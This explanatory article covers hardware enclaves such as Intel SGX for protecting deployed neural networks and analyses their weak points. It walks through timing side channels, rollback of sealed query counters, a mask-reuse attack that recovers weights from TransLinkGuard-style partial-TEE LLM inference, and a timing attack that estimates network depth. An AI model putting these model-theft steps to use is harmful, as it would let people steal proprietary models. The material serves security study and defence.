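# Hardware enclaves such as Intel SGX for protecting deployed AI models, and why they leave timing channels open

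## What an enclave protects and what a timing channel is

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Other programs, the operating system and the computer's owner cannot read or change the code and data inside it. Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a set of instructions that Intel added to its processors in 2015, creates such regions, which Intel calls enclaves, inside an ordinary program. Developers can use an enclave to run a trained neural network on someone else's hardware without handing the network over. However, an enclave does not hide how long its computations take, and a neural network's running time depends on its structure.

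Companies run models on machines they do not control for several reasons. Many rent servers from a cloud provider, which controls the underlying software and may let other customers use the same processors. Cameras, cars and drones often need immediate answers, so the model has to be stored on the device. A hospital may refuse to upload its patients' records, so the model has to run on the hospital's own computers. In each case, whoever controls the hardware could copy an unprotected model file. A thief would then have the model without paying to train it, which Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, say costs over $100 million for models such as GPT-4.

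### Architecture and parameters

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Its architecture is the number, type and size of its layers and the connections between them. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the layers that are learned during training.

A toy network could read four measurements from a blood sample and produce two scores, one for "healthy" and one for "ill", with one layer of three units between input and output. Each of these units multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products and a fifth number, and replaces a negative result with zero. The two output units each combine the three intermediate values in a similar way. This structure is the network's architecture, and its parameters are the 4 × 3 + 3 = 15 numbers in the first layer and the 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 in the second, 23 in all.

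Retraining the network on new patients changes only the 23 numbers, so one pass still takes 12 + 6 = 18 multiplications. Widening the middle layer from three units to six doubles the count to 24 + 12 = 36. Running time therefore tends to depend much more on the architecture than on the weights, though there are exceptions, such as software that skips multiplications by zero to save time.

A model's architecture is worth protecting to a company that designed its own, because finding a good design takes expert work and many trial runs. A company that has only retrained a published model may have little architecture to hide, and someone who learns an architecture still lacks the weights. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), providers commonly keep secret a large language model's number of layers, layer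 width and total parameter count, which together determine its running cost, memory use and capability.

Knowing the architecture also helps with further attacks. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, mention evasion (crafting inputs that the model gets wrong) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data). Mohammadi and colleagues rate architecture as less useful for membership inference than for evasion or for copying the model. It helps with copying because some methods for extracting weights only work on a known architecture. One example is BarraCUDA, an attack that Mohammadi and colleagues review. Researchers who already knew the architecture recovered weights from the electromagnetic emissions of a small NVIDIA GPU after recording about 15 million traces over ten days.

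### How SGX works

A developer who uses SGX splits the program in two. The part that handles the secret, here the model and the routines that run it, goes into the enclave. The rest stays outside as ordinary, untrusted software.

The enclave occupies 4-kilobyte pages in a reserved region of physical memory. The operating system maps the enclave's addresses to physical memory using page tables, as it does for any program. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)* page, the processor keeps a separate table that records which enclave owns each page and what access is allowed. This table can only add restrictions, so the kernel cannot gain access to an enclave page by changing its own page tables.

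While the operating system loads the enclave, the processor computes a 256-bit hash of the initial code and data, their layout and their permissions. Intel calls this hash the measurement. If it differs from the value the developer signed, the enclave does not start. The enclave file is readable on disk, so a developer would ship it without the weights.

Enclave data is unencrypted in the processor's registers and caches. The memory controller encrypts it before sending it to main memory, using a key that changes at every power cycle and never leaves the chip. An attacker who taps the memory bus or removes the memory modules gets only ciphertext. Processors before Intel's Ice Lake generation also kept a tree of hashes over this memory, which detected tampering and the replay of old ciphertext. The tree scaled badly to large memories, and later processors don't use it.

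That change matters when an attacker has physical access to the server. In 2025, two research teams each placed a device between the processor and memory. The WireTap team matched ciphertext to plaintext, and the Battering RAM team gained read and write access to enclave memory. Intel replied that its memory encryption doesn't cover such attacks, and pointed to an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors as added protection against Battering RAM. A model's owner still has to trust anyone with physical access to the server.

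A program can enter an enclave only through a special instruction, and only at one of a fixed set of entry points. An enclave holding an image classifier might have one entry point that takes a picture and returns a label. Code inside the enclave cannot use the operating system directly, so it has to call the untrusted part of the program to read a file or send a message. An interrupt also forces an exit. The processor saves the enclave's registers in protected memory, passes control to the operating system, and later resumes the enclave where it stopped.

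Attestation lets the model's owner check remotely which code is running before sending it any secrets. Intel describes the procedure in its *Software Guard Extensions Developer Guide*, last revised in August 2023. For a model it would go like this:

1. The owner's server sends a random number as a challenge.
2. Code in the enclave obtains a report from the processor. The report contains the measurement and the identity of the developer who signed the enclave, together with the random number and a fresh public key.
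3. A separate enclave supplied by Intel checks the report and signs it.
4. The server verifies the signature and compares the measurement with that of the code the company built. It also rejects any enclave in debug mode, since the hardware does not protect the memory of those.
5. The server encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and sends them.

An enclave loses its contents when the program closes or the computer goes to sleep. Sealing keeps an encrypted copy of the weights on disk so that the owner doesn't have to send them again each time. Code in the enclave encrypts the weights with a key that depends on both the measurement and the individual processor. Only the same, unaltered enclave on the same processor can derive that key again. Developers can instead tie the key to their signing identity, so that an updated enclave can open files from the previous version.

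For a model, confidentiality means that the host machine cannot read the weights, the code that defines the layers, the user's input or the intermediate results from memory. Integrity means that the host cannot alter a weight, replace the model with one that needs less compute or skip a layer without detection, so a user who has checked the attestation knows which model produced the answer. The host can still refuse to run the enclave, and neither property covers what an observer can infer from outside it.

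### What stays with the host

An enclave runs as part of an ordinary program and depends on the operating system, which decides when and on which core it runs, controls the interrupts, and sets up the page tables. *How Trusted Execution Environments Fuel Research on Microarchitectural Attacks*, by Schwarz and Gruss, describes how an attacker can exploit control of the page tables. A hostile kernel marks a page as absent and waits for the fault that occurs when the enclave needs it. Repeating this reveals the order in which the enclave uses its pages. If the routines for two kinds of layer lie on different pages, that order reflects the order of the layers. More generally, SGX encrypts the contents of memory but does not hide which locations a program reads and writes, as Kisand and Randmets (2025) explain in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*.

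The operating system also controls power settings. It can put the machine to sleep, which destroys the enclave, or fix the processor's frequency, which makes timings steadier. Intel's guide lists the instruction that reads the processor's cycle counter among those that fail inside an enclave, and SGX itself provides no trusted time. Code in the enclave has no dependable way to measure how long an interruption lasted, while the kernel can time the enclave to within a few cycles. Schwarz and Gruss describe an asymmetry between the attacker, who has kernel privileges, and the defender, who has only those of a normal program. Software that resists side-channel attacks elsewhere may be vulnerable inside an enclave.

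### Timing channels and who can observe them

A side channel is a way of learning a secret from the by-products of a computation, such as its power use or memory traffic. In a timing channel, the by-product is the time that all or part of the computation takes. A timing channel exists whenever the distribution of measured times differs between two possible values of the secret.

Suppose a service runs one of two language models, with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and does not disclose which. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running language models locally, reports timings for both, and for two mid-sized models, on one NVIDIA A40 GPU. The last column below gives the estimated time for an answer of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), using the paper's formula of prompt time plus the number of tokens times the time per token.

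| Model | Processing the prompt (ms) | Each token of the answer (ms) | 100-token answer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 44.0 | 7.92 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 222.8 | 49.56 | 5.18 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.5 | 17.14 | 1.80 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 64.5 | 19.52 | 2.02 |

A stopwatch is enough to tell the first two apart. Encrypting the memory would slow both models down without making their times equal.

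The other pair is harder to tell apart. Gemma processes the prompt faster but generates each token more slowly, so for an eight-token answer the two models' total times are almost the same, at about 220 milliseconds. An observer who measured only the total could not distinguish them at that length. Timing the two stages separately would distinguish them, and finer timing generally reveals more about the architecture.

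These figures come from a GPU serving one request at a time. A busy service is noisier, but if the noise is independent from one request to the next, an observer can shrink it by a factor of √n by averaging n requests. With noise of 100 milliseconds, the mean of 400 requests is accurate to about 5 milliseconds, which is enough to detect the 18-millisecond difference between Gemma's prompt time and Qwen 4B's.

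How precisely an observer can measure timing depends on their position. A *caller* can only send inputs and time the answers. Many language models send their answers token by token. According to *Mirage* (2026), the time to first token mostly reflects waiting in a queue and processing the prompt, while the gaps between later tokens mostly reflect the speed of generation. Ellis and colleagues use the time to first token to estimate the depth and size of a model behind a commercial-style interface.

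A *co-resident program* runs on the same hardware as the model without special privileges, as another cloud customer's software might. It cannot read the enclave's memory, but it shares parts of the processor with the enclave. On Intel chips, all cores typically share the last-level cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. If the program's own data is gone from part of the cache, the program can detect that something else has been using that part.

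The *host* controls the operating system, or the hypervisor that runs virtual machines, and therefore everything listed in the previous section. It can interrupt an enclave after about every instruction and time each one, which is called single-stepping. The host has the strongest of the three positions, and it is the party that an enclave is supposed to keep out. When the model runs on a user's own computer, a determined user can occupy all three positions.

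### Intel's position on side channels

Intel states in the developer guide, under "Protection from Side-Channel Attacks", that "Intel SGX does not provide explicit protection from side-channel attacks" and that the enclave's developer is responsible for addressing them. Intel acknowledges that an attacker with access to the platform can see which memory pages an enclave uses, and suggests fitting sensitive code and data within a single page. It also recommends cryptographic routines that resist side channels, and notes that its own encryption instructions take constant time.

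This advice suits an enclave that protects an encryption key. It is of little use for a neural network, because a 4-kilobyte page holds only about a thousand 32-bit weights, and a model with 100 million weights would fill nearly 100,000 pages. The section does not cover how to hide the total running time of a long computation.

Intel's web page for the SGX development kit also states that SGX is not designed to handle side-channel attacks or reverse engineering. The same page says that an attacker with full control of the platform "can be kept at bay". The two statements are compatible only if the second means that SGX stops the attacker from reading or changing the enclave's memory, but not from watching the enclave run.

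Intel later added AEX-Notify, an extension meant to stop reliable single-stepping. *AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can still count interrupts well enough for practical attacks, so the extension narrows this channel but does not close it.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP provide confidential virtual machines, which extend hardware isolation from part of one program to a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Current GPU-based protection for large models builds on these virtual machines. Kisand and Randmets note that TDX keeps attestation but drops sealing, and that most known SGX attacks and defences remain relevant to TDX.

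## MLCapsule: running a provider's model on the user's computer

Protecting a model is hardest when it runs on the user's own computer, because the user can then query the model, run other programs alongside it and control the machine itself. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) presents a complete system for this case. The user's data stays on the user's machine, while the provider keeps its weights secret and can still charge for each query. The local copy is meant to reveal no more than the model would if it ran on a server.

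### Setting up the enclave

The user runs two programs. One is the enclave's code, which the provider writes. The other is the service application, ordinary software that starts the enclave and stores its files. The user can write the service application or get it from someone they trust. Before running anything, the user can read the enclave's code and check what it sends to the provider.

The enclave then attests itself, receives the encrypted weights and seals them, as described in the previous section. The service application saves the sealed files to disk, and from then on the model runs without contact with the provider.

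### Answering a query

To classify a picture, the service application restarts the enclave and passes it the picture. Enclaves at the time had only about 90 MB of usable memory, too little for many networks, so the application can supply the sealed weights one layer at a time. For each layer, the enclave copies in the weights, decrypts them, does the layer's computation and frees the memory. After the last layer, it returns the result.

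Hanzlik and colleagues timed this on a desktop PC with an Intel i7-6700 processor, averaging 100 runs. VGG-16 and MobileNet are image classifiers, and the other rows show times for single layers.

| Network or layer | Without enclave (ms) | With MLCapsule (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 736 | 1145 | 1.6 |
| MobileNet | 197 | 427 | 2.2 |
| Convolution, 512 × 28 × 28 | 51 | 61 | 1.2 |
| Convolution, 512 × 14 × 14 | 13 | 30 | 2.3 |
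| Dense, 4096 × 4096 | 4.6 | 96.8 | 21 |

A slowdown of about two times is tolerable for many uses. The dense layer's much larger slowdown probably comes from decryption. A dense layer uses each of its 17 million weights once per input, whereas a convolution slides a small filter across the picture and reuses each weight at every position. Decrypting a weight takes the same time in both, so decryption adds more time relative to the computation in the dense layer. MLCapsule suggests that the compiler may also contribute, since it seems to optimise ordinary code better than code with SGX calls. With optimisation off, the slowdown for dense layers was only about three times.

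Memory use also affected speed. The weights of the 4096 × 4096 layer fill 64 MB, and decrypting them all at once required a second 64 MB array, which pushed the total over the enclave's memory limit. The layer then took about a second to run. Decrypting the weights in 2 MB pieces cut this to 97 milliseconds.

### Charging for queries

During set-up, the provider gives the enclave a limit, say 1,000 queries. The enclave keeps a counter in its sealed state, adds one for each classification and returns an error once the user has reached the limit. This resembles the pricing of existing server-based services such as Google's image service, which cost $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

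The counter is vulnerable because the user stores the sealed state. Sealing stops the user from reading or editing the counter, but SGX does not guarantee that a sealed file is the latest one. In a rollback attack, a user could copy the file when the counter is at zero, make 1,000 queries, close the enclave and restart it with the old copy. The enclave would accept the file as genuine and count from zero again. Hanzlik and colleagues point to existing remedies, such as hardware counters and software that spreads the record over several machines.

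MLCapsule also describes a version in which the provider approves each query. The user sends a cryptographic hash of the input, the provider signs it, and the enclave answers only if the signature matches. Restoring an old file does not help the user, since every new input needs a new signature. However, this version does not work offline, and a provider who can guess the input can confirm the guess by hashing it.

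The enclave can also run other checks on queries. One published method, Prada, looks for attempts to copy the model by comparing each query with a stored set of earlier ones. This took about 35 milliseconds for small images and 2.2 seconds for larger pictures of traffic signs. A rollback would erase those stored queries along with the counter. A defence against membership inference doesn't need a record of past queries. It blurs the model's confidence scores, most strongly where the model is most confident, and leaves the predicted label unchanged. At the strongest useful setting, the attack did little better than guessing, and the defence added 0.026 milliseconds per query.

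### What the proof establishes

Hanzlik and colleagues call the property they prove *model secrecy*. They define it with a game, a standard method in cryptography, in which an adversary tries to tell the real system from an imitation:

1. A challenger trains a model and gives the adversary its architecture, but not its weights.
2. The adversary, in the role of the user, sends a request for the model.
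3. The challenger secretly chooses between a real and a simulated world. In the real world, the adversary receives the encrypted weights. In the simulated world, a program called the simulator produces a substitute without using the weights.
4. The adversary submits as many inputs as it likes. In the real world the enclave answers. In the simulated world the simulator passes on the model's answers, as a server would.
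5. The adversary guesses which world it is in.

The system has model secrecy if there is a simulator for which every efficient adversary has only a negligible advantage. The advantage is

|Pr(adversary guesses "real" in the real world) − Pr(adversary guesses "real" in the simulated world)|,

and "negligible" means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the cryptographic keys get longer.

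The simulated world contains only the architecture and the answers that a server's customer would get. An adversary could use any additional information from the enclave to tell the two worlds apart. So if no adversary can tell them apart, a user with the enclave learns no more than a server's customer.

The proof turns the real world into the simulated one in small steps, none of which the adversary can notice. It first rules out requests from an adversary who has not run the genuine program in genuine hardware, since that would require forging an attestation. The decryption key is therefore inside the enclave, where the adversary cannot reach it. Next, the proof replaces the enclave with the model itself, which gives the same answers to queries. Finally, it replaces the encrypted weights with an encryption of zero, which the adversary could notice only by breaking the encryption. The answers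 are then the only thing the adversary sees that depends on the weights.

The theorem only compares MLCapsule with a model behind a server, and people can copy either one by querying it often enough. According to the paper, any limit on what the answers themselves reveal would have to rest on empirical data. The game also allows unlimited queries and assumes that the hardware itself holds the enclave's state, so it covers neither the payment scheme nor rollback.

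### Adding running time to the proof

The proof replaces the real processor with an idealised device that has no clock. The device's "run" operation takes an input and returns an output. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of proof gives no guarantee against side channels, including timing attacks. They do not work out what would happen if the device also returned its running time, but this is fairly easy to see from the game.

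The simulator would now have to supply a believable running time with each answer. If the architecture is public, it can do this by building a network with the same layers but random weights, running it on the same kind of processor and reporting how long that took. As long as running time does not depend on the weights, these times have the same distribution as the real ones, and the theorem still holds.

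That condition can fail, for example if the software skips multiplications by zero. MLCapsule says of side-channel attacks in general that they usually exploit flawed implementations, and that a skilled programmer can avoid memory accesses and branches that depend on secret data. This is a reasonable answer for the weights, though it relies on whoever writes the code to avoid them.

If the architecture is secret, the adversary and the simulator know only the format of the inputs and outputs. The blood-test network from the previous section has three units in its middle layer and needs 18 multiplications. Adding three more units to that layer, with all their weights set to zero, doesn't change any patient's scores, but software that doesn't skip zeros then does 36 multiplications.

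The simulator works only from the answers, which are identical for the two networks, so it has to use the same distribution of times for both. Call this distribution *S*, and call the real distributions *N* for the narrow network and *W* for the wide one. Let *d* be the total variation distance between two distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. By the triangle inequality,

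d(S, N) + d(S, W) ≥ d(N, W).

If the distance between *N* and *W* is δ, then *S* is at least δ/2 away from one of them. For that network, an adversary can tell the real world from the simulated one with an advantage of at least δ/2 after a single query. Longer keys do not reduce δ, which depends only on the networks and the processor, so the advantage is not negligible and the theorem fails. More queries usually increase the advantage, because averaging removes noise.

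For networks of realistic size, δ can be close to its maximum of 1. VGG-16 and MobileNet both classify images of the same size into the ImageNet categories, but in the enclave they took 1145 and 427 milliseconds on average. A user who knew that the enclave held one of the two could tell which from a single run, unless the times varied by hundreds of milliseconds.

A server's customer can also time responses, so a fair comparison would arguably give the simulator the server's response times. That would reduce the difference between the two settings, but an MLCapsule user could still take more precise measurements. Server response times include network delay and time spent waiting for other customers' requests, and they come from hardware the customer does not control. An MLCapsule user can run the model on an otherwise idle machine at a fixed processor frequency and time each layer separately.

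### Could MLCapsule hide the architecture?

Hanzlik and colleagues treat the architecture as public, but they write that their approach can "easily be extended" to protect it. They suggest using tools that hide an enclave's code, such as SGXElide. Such a tool would keep the user from reading the layer definitions, but it would not be enough on its own to protect the architecture.

Loading the model layer by layer leaks information about its structure, even without timing measurements. The user controls the service application, which supplies a sealed file for each layer, and can count the files to learn how many layers have weights. Encryption roughly preserves length, so a 64 MB file suggests about 17 million weights of four bytes each. A provider could prevent this by loading all the weights in one padded file, if the enclave had enough memory, but the user could still measure the running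 time.

Hiding the code also prevents users from checking that the enclave does not send their data to the provider, which MLCapsule is meant to let them do. A compromise would be to publish the general code and keep only the list of layers secret, as data. Users could also disconnect the computer after set-up.

One of MLCapsule's defences is meant to hide some details of the model's architecture. Earlier research had shown that an attacker can infer a network's filter sizes and other details from its answers to specially crafted inputs. The defence is a small network trained to recognise such inputs. In a test, it caught all 500 crafted images and let through all 500 ordinary ones, adding 0.8 milliseconds per image, although MLCapsule warns that the attack was not designed to be stealthy. The detector would not catch an observer who measures running time, because that observer can use an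 ordinary photograph.

### SGX disappears from PCs

Hanzlik and colleagues expected that every PC with an Intel processor would eventually have SGX. They built their prototype on SGX for convenience until something better was available, but did not recommend the 2018 version because the Foreshadow attack had just compromised it. Their design works with any hardware that offers the same isolation and attestation.

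The forecast turned out to be wrong. Intel dropped SGX from its Core processors with the 11th generation, whose desktop versions came out in March 2021. In January 2022, Intel vice president Rao confirmed in *Rising to the Challenge* that the company had "shifted" its plans for PCs away from SGX, but would keep it in its Xeon server processors. According to ASUS's *Which Intel Platforms Can Be Used to Play Ultra HD Blue-Ray Discs?*, Ultra HD Blu-ray discs do not play on the newer PC processors because their copy protection relied on SGX. The discs used SGX much as MLCapsule does, to protect a company's property from the owner of the computer.

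Older PCs still have SGX, but many can no longer use Intel's attestation. In 2022, Intel said that all its consumer processors with SGX supported EPID, the attestation scheme that MLCapsule describes. Intel then set 2 April 2025 as the closing date for the EPID service, and its 2026 release of the SGX software no longer includes the enclaves that EPID needs. Intel says the replacement, DCAP, requires an eighth-generation or later Core processor with a feature called Flexible Launch Control. MLCapsule was tested on a sixth-generation processor, which cannot use DCAP. On PCs, the full design is now practical only on some eighth- to tenth-generation processors.

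Intel's list of processors that support SGX, in a version from late 2024, contains only Xeon server models, though Intel warns that older processors may be missing. The largest offer up to 512 GB of protected memory each, several thousand times what MLCapsule had. Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) includes SGX among the features of the Xeon 6+ line, with a launch date of 1 June 2026. A person with a new laptop could not run a provider's model the way MLCapsule proposes, but a hospital with a recent Xeon server still could, and it could keep all the weights in the enclave at once.

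### Keeping only part of the model in the enclave

Large language models need the speed of a GPU, which a CPU cannot match even with more memory. Researchers have therefore designed systems that do most of the computation on an ordinary, unprotected GPU and only a small part in the TEE. Early versions put the network's most sensitive layers in the TEE, but anyone could copy the layers left outside.

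Later systems scramble the weights instead. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, analyse several of these, including one called TransLinkGuard. Its provider shuffles the rows of a weight matrix W into a secret order and gives the shuffled matrix to the GPU. The TEE has to put the layer's input, a list of numbers *a*, into the same order. If it did so openly, a user who knew *a* could compare the two lists and read off the order. So the TEE works in three steps:

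1. It adds a list of random numbers *m*, called a mask, to *a*, shuffles the sum and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies it by the shuffled matrix. The two shuffles cancel, which gives (a + m)W.
3. The TEE subtracts mW, which leaves the correct result, aW.

Computing mW for a fresh mask takes as much work as the multiplication that the TEE handed to the GPU. For the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3, Saini and colleagues measured more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token. A faster method is to prepare a few masks in advance, typically ten, and store each with its product. The TEE then mixes these masks in random proportions to make a new one, and mixes the stored products in the same proportions to get mW. This takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer. With a 128-token prompt, the time to first token was 3.6 seconds with prepared masks and 187 seconds with fresh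 ones.

The shortcut breaks the protection because every mask, a list of 14,336 numbers, is a mixture of the same ten lists. In three dimensions, masks mixed from two lists would all lie in one plane, so anything outside that plane would come from the data.

In the attack, the user, who controls everything outside the TEE, chooses its inputs. When the user sends a list of zeros, the TEE returns a shuffled mask with no data in it. Slightly more than ten of these are enough to work out the space that contains all the shuffled masks and build a filter that removes anything in that space. The user then sends a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, filters out the mask and sees where the 1 has moved. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole order and therefore the weights.

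Saini and colleagues simulated the TransLinkGuard protocol with ten prepared masks. The attack took about 6 minutes per layer for the 8-billion-parameter model, and at that rate all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. For a 405-billion-parameter model, it took 101 minutes per layer. The copied model was as accurate as the original and ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the TEE. Preparing more masks only made the attack take proportionally longer.

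A related attack defeats Soter and TSQP, which try to detect tampering by including test inputs with known answers in the GPU's work. These test inputs also come from a small stored set, so an attacker can recognise them, return correct results for them and falsify the rest.

Saini and colleagues assume a TEE with no side channels, so even a perfect enclave would not have stopped their attack. They also assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture, which is hard to hide in designs like these because the owner of the unprotected GPU can see the number and dimensions of the matrices it handles.

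## The 2018 attack: estimating a network's depth from its total running time

A user who knows that an enclave holds either VGG-16 or MobileNet can tell which from a single timing. Without such a shortlist, identifying the network is harder because many different networks take the same time. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, December 2018) estimates a network's depth, meaning its number of layers, from its total running time, and then searches for a substitute network of that depth. The paper appeared four months after MLCapsule and dealt with small image classifiers on an ordinary server processor.

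The timing attack was appealing because it seemed to need very little access. Earlier attacks that measured power use or cache activity required physical contact with the hardware or a program running beside the model. Another method needed only the model's answers, but it took a lot of computation. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that researchers using this method trained 10,000 networks, which took 40 days of GPU time, to learn the structure of simple digit classifiers. They guessed each property correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 35% by chance. Duddu and colleagues wanted to learn one property, the depth, from a handful of timed queries.

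### How layers add up to a running time

Most of the work in an image classifier is multiplication. For a convolutional layer, the number of multiplications is

o_w × o_h × c_o × f_w × f_h × c_i,

where o_w and o_h are the width and height of the output, f_w and f_h are the width and height of each filter, and c_i and c_o are the numbers of input and output channels. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), and each filter in a layer produces one output channel.

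The smallest network that Duddu and colleagues attacked takes 32 × 32-pixel images as input and begins with two convolutional layers, each with 32 filters of size 3 × 3. Both layers produce 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 output values. In the first layer, each value needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 multiplications, or 884,736 in total. The second layer receives 32 channels instead of three, so each value needs 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 multiplications, or 9,437,184 in total. The second layer therefore needs nearly eleven times as many multiplications as the first, although both have the same number and size of filters.

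A dense layer with m inputs and n outputs needs m × n multiplications. Pooling layers shrink the picture by keeping only the largest value in each small patch, so they compare numbers instead of multiplying them.

Each layer needs the output of the one before it, so the layers run in sequence and their times add up:

T = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_L.

Later work supports treating a network's total running time as the sum of its layers' times. In *Collate*, Huai, Liu and colleagues (2022) added up estimates for individual layers to predict the running time of whole networks on a small NVIDIA computer, with an error of about 6%. They found that running time was much less closely related to a network's total number of arithmetic operations. It also depends on memory traffic and how the software divides up the work.

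If every layer took the same time *c*, the depth would be T/c. VGG-style networks come fairly close to this because their designers add channels as the picture gets smaller. In the small network above, the second, fourth and sixth convolutional layers have 32, 64 and 128 filters, and each needs 9,437,184 multiplications. Adding a layer to such a network therefore tends to add a similar amount of time, wherever the layer goes.

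### The attack

The published attack has four steps:

1. The attacker times 100 networks of known depth on the same kind of processor as the target's.
2. The attacker fits a regressor, a program that learns from these examples to predict depth from running time.
3. The attacker queries the target, averages the running times and gets an estimated depth from the regressor.
4. The attacker searches among networks of that depth for one that behaves like the target.

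In the search, a small controller network chooses a filter size (3 × 3 or 5 × 5) and a number of filters (32, 64 or 128) for each layer. The resulting network then trains for 20 passes over the data, learning to reproduce the target's outputs instead of the true labels. Its accuracy determines a reward, which the controller uses to improve its next design. After 50 designs, the attacker keeps the most accurate one.

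The search needs training data, which the attacker is not supposed to have. Duddu and colleagues suggest sampling similar images and keeping those that the target classifies with high confidence, since these probably come from its training set. They do not report testing this step. Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

### How accurate the depth estimates were

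Duddu and colleagues compared five regressors. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its mean squared error was 3.77, so it was typically wrong by about √3.77 ≈ 1.9 layers. It explained 86% of the variation in depth (R² = 0.86). Always guessing the average depth would therefore have given a typical error of about 5 layers, so running time removed much of the uncertainty. A linear model did nearly as well, with a mean squared error of 4.47.

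They then tried the attack on three VGG-style networks. The multiplication counts below come from applying the formula to the published lists of layers. The depth includes pooling layers but excludes the final dense layer that the parameter counts imply.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True depth | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Random forest estimate | 8.8 | 10.15 | 12.8 |
| Boosted trees estimate | 8.1 | 10.02 | 12.6 |
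| Running time (ms) | 36 | 107 | 186 |
| Multiplications (millions) | 38.7 | 43.4 | 62.2 |
| Accuracy of the target | 88.03% | 89.26% | 90.19% |
| Accuracy of the substitute | 86.06% | 85.65% | 85.3% |

Duddu and colleagues say all three depths were estimated correctly, but this depends on rounding every prediction up, so that 10.15 and even 10.02 count as 11. With ordinary rounding, the random forest is right for two of the three networks and the boosted trees for one. Rounding up would be reasonable for a regressor known to underestimate, but the paper gives no evidence of that beyond these three networks. If a regressor overestimates as often as it underestimates, rounding up makes its estimates half a layer too deep on average.

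A larger problem is that running time also depends on the width of the layers. Duddu and colleagues argue that the computations within a layer can run in parallel, so that ideally only depth would matter, but acknowledge that real processors fall short of this. A sample of their own timings, sorted here by number of parameters, shows how far short:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
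| VGG16, reduced | 133.0 | 0.50 |
| VGG19, reduced | 136.6 | 0.55 |
| VGG16, standard | 138.4 | 0.60 |
| VGG19, standard | 143.7 | 0.76 |
| VGG16, enlarged | 156.1 | 0.86 |
| VGG19, enlarged | 168.4 | 1.11 |

The enlarged VGG16 is slower than the standard VGG19, although it has fewer layers. In this sample, running time rises steadily with the number of parameters but not with the number of layers. An attacker who saw a time of 0.8 seconds could not tell whether the network was a VGG19 or a somewhat wider VGG16. Ellis and colleagues also infer depth from running time in their 2026 attack on language models, but they first estimate the width separately.

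The paper is also unclear about the regressor's inputs. The formal description mentions only running time, but the caption to these timings also lists the number of parameters. If the regressor used the parameter count, the reported errors would be too low for a real attack, because an attacker would not know that count for a secret network.

Model 2 does only 12% more multiplications than Model 1 but took three times as long to run. Duddu and colleagues do not explain the jump, which may come from software overheads. It means that the number of multiplications alone does not account very well for the running times they measured.

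### Local timing and matching hardware

Duddu and colleagues timed the networks on their own server, averaging 20 runs, with a Python function that counts the processor time a program uses. This function ignores time spent waiting and adds together the work of all the processor's cores. A caller on the internet cannot take this measurement. The caller sees only the delay before the answer arrives, which the paper models as

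response time = a × processing time + network time + jitter,

where *a* is a scaling factor and jitter is random variation in the network delay. Averaging many queries reduces the jitter, but the attacker still has to estimate the fixed network time and subtract it. The paper describes this as a possible extension and does not test it.

The attacker also needs the same kind of processor as the target. Huai and colleagues measured one image classifier, AlexNet, on several small devices and got times from 13.6 to 236 milliseconds, so a regressor fitted on one device could be useless on another. Duddu and colleagues reply that cloud companies publish which processors they use and rent them to anyone. That is a fair answer if the model has a processor to itself, but a busy service may also distort the timing by making requests wait or processing several together.

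The regressor is also specific to the input size. The same VGG network took 0.44 seconds on MNIST's small grey images of digits and 0.64 seconds on CIFAR-10. This is less of an obstacle, since a caller has to know the input format to use the model.

### Did knowing the depth help the search?

All three substitutes came within five percentage points of their targets' accuracy. This is the paper's main result, but it does not show that the depth estimate helped, because Duddu and colleagues did not run the search without the estimate or with a wrong one. They also did not try picking 50 designs at random. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends this baseline because random search is often very competitive.

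The results give some reason for doubt. As the targets' accuracy rose from 88% to 90%, the substitutes' accuracy fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.3%. That would be expected if 50 short training runs produce a network with about 85% accuracy whatever the target.

The depth estimate narrows the search much more for shallow networks than for deep ones. Each convolutional layer has six options, from two filter sizes and three filter counts. The substitute for Model 1 has eight convolutional layers and a final averaging layer, which gives 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible designs. Model 3's twelve convolutional layers give 6¹², or about 2.2 billion. An attacker who knew only that there were at most twelve such layers would face about 2.6 billion designs. Learning that there are eight rules out more than 99.9% of these, while learning that there are twelve rules out only about a sixth. In every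 case, 50 trials cover a tiny fraction of the remaining designs.

The search also could not have found the targets' real architectures, because it replaced pooling layers with convolutions and allowed at most 128 filters per layer, while Models 2 and 3 have layers with 256. The substitute for Model 1 mixes the two filter sizes and has 535,114 parameters, compared with 309,290 in the original. The attack produced networks of similar accuracy, so "stealing" in the title means copying a model's function more than its design.

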